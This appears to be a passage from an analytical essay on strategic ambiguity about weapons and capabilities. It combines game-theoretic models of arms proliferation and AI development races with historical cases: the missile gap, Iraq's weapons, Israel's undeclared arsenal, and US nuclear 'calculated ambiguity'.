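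A country will keep its capabilities secret if it doesn't know what its opponent fears. In a simple model in *The Hobbesian Trap*, a big power may attack a small one that may be armed. A greedy big power wants the small power's resources and attacks if it thinks the target is probably unarmed. A fearful one worries that the weapons will reach terrorists and attacks if it thinks the target is probably armed. For example, the greedy type might attack when the chance of weapons is below 30 per cent and the fearful type when it is above 50 per cent. A small power that invests just enough for a 40 per cent chance of having weapons, and then refuses inspections, would be safe from both. Compulsory inspections would expose it to the greedy type if they found no weapons and to the fearful type if they found some.

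Here a maxmin rival would be harder to manage than one that uses probabilities. If the big power knew only that the chance of the small power having weapons was between 20 and 60 per cent, both types would plan for 60. This would deter the greedy type, for which attacking is the risky choice, but the fearful type would attack, because it sees leaving the small power alone as the risky choice. Unlike the two small countries in Greenberg's peace negotiation, these two types plan for the same end of the range, so a small power that wants to be safe from both needs a narrow range.

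*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) replaces the single opponent of uncertain type with two opponents, one inclined to attack a weak country and the other to pre-empt a strong one. Whether ambiguity is an equilibrium then depends on how hawkish the opponents are and how accurate their intelligence is.

### The arms proliferation game

In the fuller model that Baliga and Sjöström published in 2008, play proceeds in five steps:

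1. The big power may send a message.
2. The small power decides whether to invest in a weapons programme, which may fail.
3. If it has invested, it privately learns the result.
4. It allows or refuses inspections, which never make mistakes.
5. The big power decides whether to attack.

Most small powers are "normal", but a few are "crazy", meaning they value the weapons for their own sake and might share them with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but can't tell whether the government that owns them is normal or crazy.

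The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. The programme costs 3.6 and succeeds half the time. If attacked, the small power loses 11 if it is unarmed and 1 if it is armed. The big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 8, and only the big power knows it. The big power loses an extra 10 if it attacks an armed small power. If it leaves an armed small power alone, it loses 2 if that power is normal and 12 if it is crazy. One small power in ten is crazy, so the average loss from leaving an armed one alone is 3.

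The big power can then be one of three types. Doves (20 per cent of the possibilities) have a gain below 0 and don't want to attack even an unarmed country. Opportunists (70 per cent) have a gain between 0 and 7 and attack an unarmed target but not an armed one. Hawks (10 per cent) have a gain above 7 and attack even if they know that the target is armed.

Under full disclosure, an unarmed small power faces an 80 per cent chance of attack, and an armed one faces 10 per cent. Without a programme, the small power expects to lose 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. With one, it expects to lose 8.05: 3.6 for the programme, 4.4 from attacks that follow a failure and 0.05 from attacks that follow a success. The small power therefore always invests, and ends up armed half the time.

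Under full ambiguity, the small power refuses every inspection. The crazy type still always invests, but the normal type does so only a quarter of the time, which leaves a 16 per cent chance that the country is armed. That is enough to deter opportunists whose gain is below 0.8, and the risk of attack for an unarmed country falls from 80 to 72 per cent. At 72 per cent, the normal type expects to lose 7.92 whether it invests or not, so it is content to invest only some of the time. (Governments needn't literally toss coins. If only the small power knows what its programme would cost, it can invest when the cost is low and not otherwise, and the big power faces the same doubt.)

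An armed small power could still announce its weapons in the hope of deterring opportunists. In this equilibrium, the big power would infer that the small power was crazy and would attack it. Baliga and Sjöström defend that inference by pointing out that the crazy type gains more from keeping its weapons in peacetime and so has more reason to disclose them. The result depends heavily on this inference. If the big power lost less than 10 by leaving weapons with a crazy owner, disclosure would always help to deter an attack, and the secrecy would unravel as in Sobel.

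Every type of big power prefers ambiguity in this example, because it faces an armed opponent 16 per cent of the time instead of 50. The normal small power also does slightly better, losing 7.92 on average instead of 8.05. But ambiguity would leave it worse off if it lost 12 from an attack when unarmed and 2 when armed. This is because opportunists with gains between 0.8 and 7 now attack without knowing whether it is armed, so they sometimes attack when seeing its weapons would have deterred them. Although the small power arms less often, the overall chance of an attack rises from 45 to 72 per cent. That chance could fall instead if a larger share of opportunists were weakly tempted.

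The value of secrecy also depends on what the weapons cost to develop:

| Cost of the programme in this example | Effect of ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Above 3.9 | No benefit to the big power, since a normal small power would not arm even under full disclosure |
| 3.4 to 3.9 | Every type of big power prefers ambiguity |
| 1.7 to 3.4 | Some opportunists prefer disclosure, and messages can separate them from other types |
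| Below 1.7 | A normal small power always invests, and a conciliatory message does not reassure it |

In the third row, Baliga and Sjöström find a mixed equilibrium in which the big power can demand inspections or send a conciliatory message. If the programme costs 2.5, big powers with gains between 0.25 and 5.75 demand inspections, and the small power responds by always investing and revealing any weapons it obtains. Doves and hawks send the conciliatory message because inspections wouldn't change what they do and they would rather not provoke a weapons programme. The opportunists whose gains are closest to theirs also send it. After a conciliatory message, the small power refuses inspections, and its normal type invests 86 per cent of the time. Half of the big powers that send the message attack anyway, including some opportunists that visible weapons would have deterred. If hawks were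 much more common than doves, the small power would stop believing the message and the equilibrium would no longer exist.

Every type of big power does at least as well in this equilibrium as under full disclosure, because it could get the same result as disclosure by demanding inspections. For an AI developer, the attack might be sabotage and the hidden weapon an unreleased system. The model then implies that a government that insists on full disclosure may give the developer a reason to build the system the government is looking for.

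### Objections to deterrence by doubt

Benson and Wen (2012) argue in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* that such cases are rare. In their version, a weapons programme always succeeds, and the stronger power can attack or offer to pay its opponent to disarm. The stronger power never sees whether its opponent is highly motivated to own nuclear weapons, but it can use inspections to see whether the opponent has armed.

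Benson and Wen do find a case for secrecy. Under inspections, arming signals high motivation, which makes the stronger power more willing to attack. That danger can lead even an unmotivated country to arm in self-defence, whereas under ambiguity it would have stayed unarmed and safe. But everyone prefers ambiguity in this case only if the stronger power is moderately worried about the weapons and a motivated country finds them worth their cost in a war but even more valuable in peacetime. They suggest India before its 1998 nuclear test as one of the few likely examples.

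Inspections lead to less conflict or less arming over a wider range of conditions. Suppose the stronger power is very worried, and weapons would not repay their cost if the other country had to fight. With inspections, the stronger power can threaten to attack if and only if it sees arming, so the other country stays unarmed and nobody attacks. Without them, its decision to attack can't depend on what the other country does. The other country expects an attack and arms, and the stronger power attacks. Inspections also make payment more attractive, because the stronger power is less likely to pay for the surrender of weapons that don't exist.

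The disagreement is partly about what the weaker country would do if it had to be open. Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on cases where it would arm, because arming makes it safer. Benson and Wen show that visible arming can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. A threat to punish a forbidden AI training run has the same weakness as the stronger power's threat in their model. It gives a developer little reason to stop if the government can't tell whether the run is taking place.

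Secrecy about strength can also obstruct a negotiated settlement. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of formal models, distinguishes this from secrecy about preferences, such as how much each side minds fighting. If both sides know the balance of power, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and each side will prefer its share to a war, however much it minds fighting. If strength is private, a strong country wants more than an average share, and a weak one has reason to pose as strong. The only way to discourage this is to attach a risk of war to the larger share. No bargaining procedure can then guarantee peace, even if both sides can sign a binding treaty. So a leader that is vague about its AI capabilities may prevent some agreements that would still be possible if it were vague only about its aims.

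### Knowing where the others stand in a race

In the games above, arming is a yes-or-no decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully competing teams build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit R, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

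With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses R/(2e).
- If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses its lead divided by e.

Under private information, strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. Under public information, the stronger team's care depends on its lead, however capable it is. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The formulas in the paper give these overall risks for two teams:

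| Enmity (e) | Upper limit of capability (R) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every case. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A laboratory that constantly tests its own systems is closer to having private information, so its practical choice is whether to learn about its competitors as well.

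At maximum enmity, that knowledge never reduces the danger and often increases it. It does reduce the danger in the third row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters little compared with cutting corners. As R grows, public information becomes more dangerous than private information again, because under private information the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, and that becomes unlikely faster than a close race between the top two does.

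In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states again trade safety for performance, but the better performer only has better odds. If the states' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. With m at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. With m at 10, the same lead gives 88 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once the remaining steps are clear.

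Disclosure may reveal that states are far apart, which lets the stronger one be careful, or that they are close, which makes both cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private information becomes safer at m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, openness may be only slightly more dangerous. With the same values and no luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent whether information is public or private.

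Vagueness about capabilities therefore seems most useful late in a close race between bitter opponents, and harmful while luck still matters a great deal. But a government would have to know which stage it was in. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on m, and note that a state might cut corners just because it believes its rival considers the race decisive. They also fix in advance what each state knows, so neither can choose to disclose, bluff or spy. In their basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness can cause one too, as it could if both states were running dangerous AI systems, each state takes less care and the risk is higher under all three information conditions.

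In both race models, each team also knows how likely every level of capability is, which a vague leader may not reveal. In the contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues with maximum enmity, a rival values only a safe victory of its own. It does best with a safety level of 1/(m(1 − P)), capped at 1, where P is its chance of winning. If m is 5, it chooses 0.4 in an even contest and close to 0.2 if it is far behind. A maxmin rival plans for the strongest leader it can't rule out, so a leader that hints at a huge advantage pushes it towards 0.2 even if the two are evenly matched. If the leader kept its own safety at 0.4, that rival would win 73 per cent of the time, with a system that has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Proof that the race was close would make this rival more careful, although the same news makes rivals that work with probabilities less careful.

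## Historical cases of hidden or exaggerated weapons

Governments have often had to guess at an enemy's weapons, and some archives showing how they did so are now open. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles it had not built, Iraq could not convince Washington that it had destroyed its chemical weapons, and Israel has never admitted to having a nuclear arsenal.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could reach the United States. It launched the first two satellites that autumn. American intelligence could follow launches from the Soviet test range but had few ways of seeing what the Soviets were building elsewhere. That December, analysts estimated that Moscow could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a review that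 Howard Stoertz drafted in 1968.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact a few months later. Khrushchev also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He was bluffing, but Soviet secrecy made the bluff hard to expose. Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that when Khrushchev's son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

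Parkinson and Potter compare the forecasts that American intelligence agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts knew they had little evidence. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. But American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, so the analysts decided that the lack of evidence did not rule out missiles.

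Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, explained the problem in a briefing note that Stoertz attached to his review. Kent thought the analysts' estimates of the missile's range and accuracy were fairly well founded. But the evidence on production and deployment was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them anyway because the weapon was too important to leave out. In Ellsberg's terms, the analysts faced something close to risk about the missile's performance but ambiguity about the size of the force.

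Satellites changed this, starting with the first usable photographs in August 1960, three months after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 and ended spy flights over the Soviet Union. The photographs were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the great missile programme was practically nonexistent. Better photographs that summer showed several launch complexes, which looked much like installations at the test range. Analysts therefore knew what to look for, and could see that many suspected areas had no such complexes. Once they had good coverage of more than half of the territory most likely to contain missiles, their failure to find more was evidence that the Soviet Union had few.

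In the *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. The agencies' earlier estimate for the medium-range missiles that threatened Europe had been much more accurate, and they kept it at 250 to 300 launchers.

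### What Washington built

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and he expanded American forces soon after taking office in January 1961. He sped up the submarine-launched Polaris missile by nine to ten months (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961) and added ten Polaris submarines and 150 land-based Minuteman missiles (Time, *Action in the E Ring*). His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later told the broadcaster WGBH that it took him only three or four weeks to discover that the gap was in America's favour.

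Most of the build-up was still to come. Later that year, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended going from 122 ICBMs and Polaris missiles in mid-1961 to 1,887 in mid-1967. McNamara thought the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers at the time. The plan included 1,000 Minutemen and 656 Polaris missiles, and the United States had launchers for exactly those numbers when he spoke in San Francisco in September 1967. Satellite photographs had reduced the estimate of the Soviet force to about a tenth of the earlier forecast, but the United States did not reduce its own plans by anything close to that much.

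Photographs show only weapons that already exist. McNamara called the size of the future Soviet force "intrinsically uncertain" because it depended on decisions that Soviet leaders might not have made yet and that American choices would influence. He expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, while the Air Force's most pessimistic estimate was about 850. His own plan gave the United States 849 at that date. A rival has a similar problem when an AI laboratory publishes test scores for its current models, because the rival may fear the next model more.

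McNamara also planned for hardened Soviet missile silos. He had no evidence of them, but he thought building them would be a logical choice. His list of targets for 1967 allowed for 400 to 1,100 of them. But 800 of the 1,350 to 2,200 targets on the list were cities, airfields, air defences and other sites unrelated to the number of Soviet missiles. He would therefore have wanted a large force even if he had known exactly what the Soviets had.

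McNamara set limits on this worst-case planning. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 missiles by 1967, and their proposals would have cost about $10 billion more than his over five years. He tested both plans on the assumption that everything went badly, and found that in 1965 either force would still have destroyed 69 per cent of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities. The larger force would have destroyed 80 per cent of the bomber bases instead of 58, but he did not consider the difference worth the money. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because Moscow would probably find it intolerable and start an arms race. As insurance against a much larger Soviet force, he expanded the capacity to produce Minutemen so that he could order more if intelligence showed a need. In his 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence", he said that security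 depended on assuming "a worst plausible case", a standard that considerably narrowed the cases to plan for.

Mahnken and Evans (2019) argue in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict* that doubt about a rival's ability to carry out a disarming first strike can drive states to enlarge and protect their nuclear forces. McNamara's plan fits this description. The missiles he proposed to add threatened Soviet targets, but all of them were mobile or in hardened, dispersed silos, which made them harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

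Khrushchev seems to have gained little from his missile boasts. In late 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Germany and Berlin, but he eased the pressure in the first half of 1959, when American fear of his missiles was high. After the supposed missile gap disappeared, Kennedy had a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly describe American nuclear strength. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy feared Moscow might believe his campaign speeches about American weakness.

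### Pessimism, politics or error

Service rivalry explains some of this behaviour at least as well as ambiguity aversion does. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, the CIA's director favoured 400, and the Army and Navy said 200. The services were competing for the same budget, and a large Soviet force seemed to require American land-based missiles, which the Air Force would operate. Thielmann thinks it is hard to be sure of the Air Force's motives, but notes that it benefited from high estimates.

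The services' requests for the 1963 budget are more revealing. The Air Force asked for 600 more Minuteman missiles and no Polaris missiles, while the Navy asked for 160 Polaris missiles and only 100 Minutemen. If the Air Force had truly feared a surprise attack by hundreds of hidden missiles, it should have wanted some missiles hidden on submarines, even if the Navy commanded them.

Party politics mattered too. Kennedy told a television audience in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he became president. But the main intelligence forecast had hardly changed by election day, so Kennedy could find official support for his claim, even if he chose the most alarming version.

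American analysts also made a plain mistake. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and they reasonably assumed that it would deploy the missile in large numbers. But the SS-6 was enormous and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. None of the forecast ranges had allowed for this. The low end of the main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the true figure, and even the Army and Navy's forecast for mid-1963 was more than twice the true figure. A planner who used the best guess instead of the worst case would still have seen a dangerous gap.

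In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the belief that American officials always overestimated the Soviet threat. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971. The middle of the forecast range exceeded the true number in only two cases, and even the top of the range reached it in only nine. For ICBMs, the middle averaged two-thirds of what the Soviet Union eventually deployed. He suspected that embarrassment over the earlier overestimates behind the "missile gap" had led officials to underestimate instead.

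This is good evidence against a fixed habit of exaggeration. It is weaker evidence about worst-case planning, because a government can forecast too low and still buy weapons to meet the highest threat in its forecast range. On worst-case planning, Wohlstetter argued separately that a bigger threat doesn't always justify a bigger response. McNamara argued against a large missile-defence system on the grounds that the Soviet Union could easily overwhelm it. In such cases, a rival that fears the worst may give up on a weapon because it expects the weapon to fail.

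### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian forces and its own people in the 1980s. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, it promised to surrender its weapons but hid some from United Nations inspectors. When the inspectors caught it lying, Saddam Hussein had the remaining weapons destroyed in secret and without documentation. Iraq had dismantled all its programmes by the end of the 1990s, but had also destroyed much of the proof. The historian Helfont reconstructs these events from captured Iraqi records and later scholarship in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, published by War on the Rocks.

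American officials interpreted new evidence in light of Iraq's earlier lies. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived, which he took as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Captured records show that the Iraqis were worried that residue from a programme that had ended would set off a false alarm. The United States and its allies invaded the following month and found no such weapons.

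Many people concluded that Saddam had deliberately maintained doubt about his weapons. Baliga and Sjöström, who used Iraq to motivate their arms proliferation game, cite a post-war study by Woods, Lacey and Williamson. It reported that Saddam refused to remove all doubt because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. Under interrogation, he told an FBI agent that he feared an Iranian invasion. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons, also reported that senior Iraqi officials all saw Iran as their main enemy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No WMD, but Hussein's threat clear*. If this account is right, Saddam needed Iran to think he might have the weapons and the United States to think he didn't, but he couldn't send them different messages.

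Helfont rejects the claim that Iraq pursued a strategy of "deterrence by doubt." Scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. The general who coined the phrase later withdrew the claim, saying Western press reports had influenced him. Iraq had been telling the world for a decade that it had no weapons of mass destruction. In the late 1990s, Saddam privately told his own leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

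The lack of a written plan does not rule out a deliberate policy of ambiguity, since Duelfer found that the regime took care to avoid written records, as PBS (2004) reported. The closed-door denials are stronger evidence against such a policy, because a leader who wanted to keep his enemies guessing would have had little reason to tell a roomful of officials that there were no hidden weapons. The regime's refusal to do more to remove doubt also falls short of a policy of creating it.

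There are other explanations for Saddam's refusal to give a full account of the deception. He had given the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected him from coups. Full disclosure would have meant opening that agency to inspectors, and American intelligence, which wanted him overthrown, had penetrated the inspection teams. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) emphasises that neither further revelations nor continued denial was likely to get the sanctions lifted. Each admission gave the inspectors more evidence of past lying and another reason to press harder. Saddam also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out his policy, so Iraqi officials contradicted one another.

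On this evidence, Iraq's government could not end the ambiguity it had created, because its rival no longer believed what it said and it no longer expected a reward for saying more. That probably makes Iraq a poor example of strategic ambiguity.

Scholars also dispute whether worst-case reasoning then led Washington to war. Debs and Monteiro argue that the main aim was to stop a suspected nuclear programme before it made Saddam immune to attack. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which stresses the desire to preserve and extend American power. If the hegemony school is right, doubt about the weapons helped to justify the war but was not its main cause, and the United States might still have invaded a more open Iraq. Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation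 and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that information available at the time undermined the case for war, but public debate failed to bring this out.

Even on the security school's account, Washington did not follow the maxmin rule, which requires equal pessimism about every option. The worst result of waiting was an Iraq with nuclear weapons. The worst result of invading was a long and bloody war against an army that might use chemical weapons, as Saddam had authorised his commanders to do in 1991 if necessary to protect Baghdad. Yet Debs and Monteiro write that American leaders expected the war to be fairly cheap. They were pessimistic about Iraq's weapons when they considered waiting but optimistic when they considered attacking.

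### Israel's unacknowledged arsenal

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require it to accept inspections. According to the usual explanation, which Baliga and Sjöström take from a 2006 press report, this opacity deters attack while avoiding the sanctions or regional arms race that an open declaration might bring. They also quote a North Korean vice foreign minister who similarly justified vagueness to visiting American scientists by saying that the United States might act against his country if it knew the weapons existed.

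Few governments doubt that Israel has nuclear weapons. Neighbours that plan for the worst case have for decades assumed that it does, so its official silence can't add much to their fears. The silence may help instead because an Arab government can tolerate an unannounced arsenal more easily than a public test, after which its own citizens and generals would demand a response. If so, the silence restrains neighbours by making inaction less embarrassing, much more than by keeping them uncertain.

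The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Egypt never built a bomb, but it and Syria went to war with Israel in 1973, when reports of an Israeli bomb were already circulating. Several states in the region later started nuclear programmes. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

Those programmes count against opacity only to the extent that Israel was the reason for them. Iraq is a doubtful case, because Duelfer found that Iran was Saddam's main motive for wanting such weapons. However, that finding rests largely on Saddam's later years in power, so it is weaker evidence of Iraq's motive for the reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Iran revived its nuclear programme in the 1980s, during its war with Iraq. An openly declared Israeli arsenal might have led to the same programmes or to more, and nobody can say which with much confidence.

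### Attacks that never came

Deterrence is hard to study because when it succeeds, nothing happens. Iran did not invade Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Fear of hidden chemical weapons may have been one reason, but Iran had also fought an exhausting eight-year war, and American forces were in the Gulf. Historians would need the Iranian files to learn whether that fear deterred Iran, because the captured Iraqi files can at best show what Saddam hoped Tehran would think.

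Cases where ambiguity backfired are much easier to find than cases where it deterred a rival. Americans held hearings and inquiries about the missile gap and Iraq because the estimates had been so wrong. A rival that dropped a plan because it wasn't sure what it would face would have had no reason to publicise the decision. Famous cases therefore probably make hidden weapons look more dangerous than they usually are. Wohlstetter avoided part of this problem by collecting every long-range forecast in his source instead of only the notorious ones. But he was testing whether officials exaggerated, and had no similar list of attacks that doubt had prevented.

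The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of vagueness. The Soviet Union was a nuclear power that Washington could not safely attack, while Iraq was a weak state that Washington expected to defeat. That difference alone could explain why the United States built missiles in response to the Soviet Union but invaded Iraq, even if it had been equally uncertain about both.

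## The record of vague commitments: nuclear threats and Taiwan

The United States is known to have nuclear weapons, but American governments have long refused to say exactly when they would use them, or whether they would fight to defend Taiwan. Both are examples of red-line ambiguity. Researchers know much more about why Washington chose to be vague than about how its rivals reacted.

### The 1991 warning to Iraq

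"Calculated ambiguity" means leaving open whether the United States would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. James Baker, the secretary of state during the 1991 Gulf War, coined the phrase to describe American policy towards Iraq. Mazzone (2025) reports that the Pentagon has endorsed the idea in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, since the first edition in 1994.

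*Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) reconstructs the warnings Washington gave Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. On 9 January 1991, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks, the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations or terrorism against the coalition. Bush threatened Saddam and his country with a "terrible price" if he ordered such acts, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister plainly that the United States would seek to remove the regime if Iraq used chemical weapons. By his own account, Baker also deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible. Bush had already decided in December that he would not use nuclear weapons, even in response to a chemical attack.

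Iraq committed two of the three acts that Bush had warned against. Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and Iraqi forces set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields. Iraq did not commit the third act, which was firing chemical or biological weapons.

Iraq's former head of military intelligence later said that fear of nuclear retaliation had decided the matter. Sagan distrusts this testimony. After the war, Iraq had reason to pose as the victim of nuclear threats, and Saddam could more easily tell his generals that he had spared the country a nuclear attack than that he had feared for his own position.

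The captured Iraqi files complicate every simple explanation of Saddam's restraint. In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), the researcher David Palkki considers three. The first is fear of nuclear retaliation, but Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons even if he held back his own weapons, and he rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. The second is fear of being overthrown, but he had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him. The third is technical trouble, but his weapons chief told him in January 1991 that everything was ready. Palkki concludes that deterrence worked, but for several reasons.

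The first two objections apply well beyond Iraq. A threat deters its target only if the target expects to be better off holding back. If a maxmin rival's worst case is destruction whether or not it crosses the line, even a frightening threat gives it no reason to hold back. A leader that is vague about its intentions can therefore weaken its own vague threats.

Saddam's government seems to have seen some benefit in restraint. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter that also draws on the captured files, Iraqi leaders thought an American nuclear strike would become more likely as American losses mounted. They avoided using chemical weapons first because they feared escalation, and kept them in reserve to deter a nuclear attack. They kept preparing for a nuclear attack although the Los Angeles Times had reported in October 1990, citing American military officials, that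 Washington had no plans to use nuclear weapons even after a chemical attack. A pessimist would discount such a report, as the players in Ui's model discount good news from a source of unknown quality.

### The commitment trap

Sagan argues that deterrence needs only an expected punishment that outweighs the gain, and he rejects the common belief that it also needs uncertainty. Hinting at nuclear retaliation raises what the president would lose by doing nothing, but it doesn't change the interests at stake or the military drawbacks of retaliating, which an adversary can estimate for itself. The threat is credible because making it increases the chance that the president will carry it out, which Sagan calls the commitment trap.

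A nuclear threat can deter chemical attacks and still make American nuclear use more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an adversary would gain 10 from a chemical attack and lose 200 if the United States replied with nuclear weapons. It would hold back if the chance of such a reply were above 5 per cent, so a threat that raises the chance from 2 to 8 per cent deters it. But some attacks may happen anyway, perhaps because a commander acts without orders. If the threat cuts the chance of an attack from 20 to 10 per cent, the overall chance of American nuclear use doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. With these numbers, the threat makes nuclear use less likely only if it prevents more than three-quarters of attacks.

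Sagan's main historical example is Cuba. In September 1962 Kennedy warned vaguely that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there. Moscow had already decided to send them. When Kennedy learned of them in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He felt his warning now forced him to respond.

In a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais asked why there would be a trap if nobody had promised a nuclear response. He also could not believe that a president would order one to protect a reputation. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports both the trap argument and Tertrais's reply. Vague words pushed Kennedy to act but left him free to choose a naval blockade over an air strike.

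The dispute depends partly on how pessimistic the adversary is. A maxmin adversary that can't rule out an 8 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation holds back even if the true chance stays at 2 per cent and the president is no more committed than before. Bush's warning may have worked this way, since Iraq prepared for a nuclear strike that he had already ruled out. Such a warning would be hard to repeat, because Bush and Baker later revealed the decision in their memoirs. Sagan expects future presidents to make more explicit threats so that nobody thinks they are bluffing again.

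Vagueness also requires discipline from everyone who speaks for a government. In 1996 a Pentagon official named a particular nuclear bomb as the weapon for destroying a suspected chemical plant in Libya. After an outcry, the Pentagon announced it was not considering nuclear weapons at all. Two years later the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction.

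The danger closest to racing is that a government that fears a nuclear strike on its capital may authorize field commanders to fire without further orders. Sagan cites evidence that Saddam did this with a special missile unit that had 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer with authority to retaliate might have wondered the same thing. But Saddam had announced such orders in April 1990 with an Israeli attack in mind, so American vagueness was at most part of the cause.

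### The dispute over no first use

A no-first-use pledge, a promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, would replace calculated ambiguity with a definite rule. Supporters expect it to make crises less dangerous, reduce hostility and help arms control. *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (Mount, 2024) applies this case to China. Supporters also worry about the example nuclear threats set. Sagan notes that during the Gulf War Rajiv Gandhi, then leader of India's Congress Party, said for the first time that India should test and deploy nuclear weapons if the United States used its own.

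Opponents of a no-first-use policy worry more about American allies. *No First Use* (Dodge and Payne, 2024) cites a warning from former defence secretary William Perry that allies who lose confidence in American protection will want their own nuclear weapons. Each side therefore thinks the other's policy would lead more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

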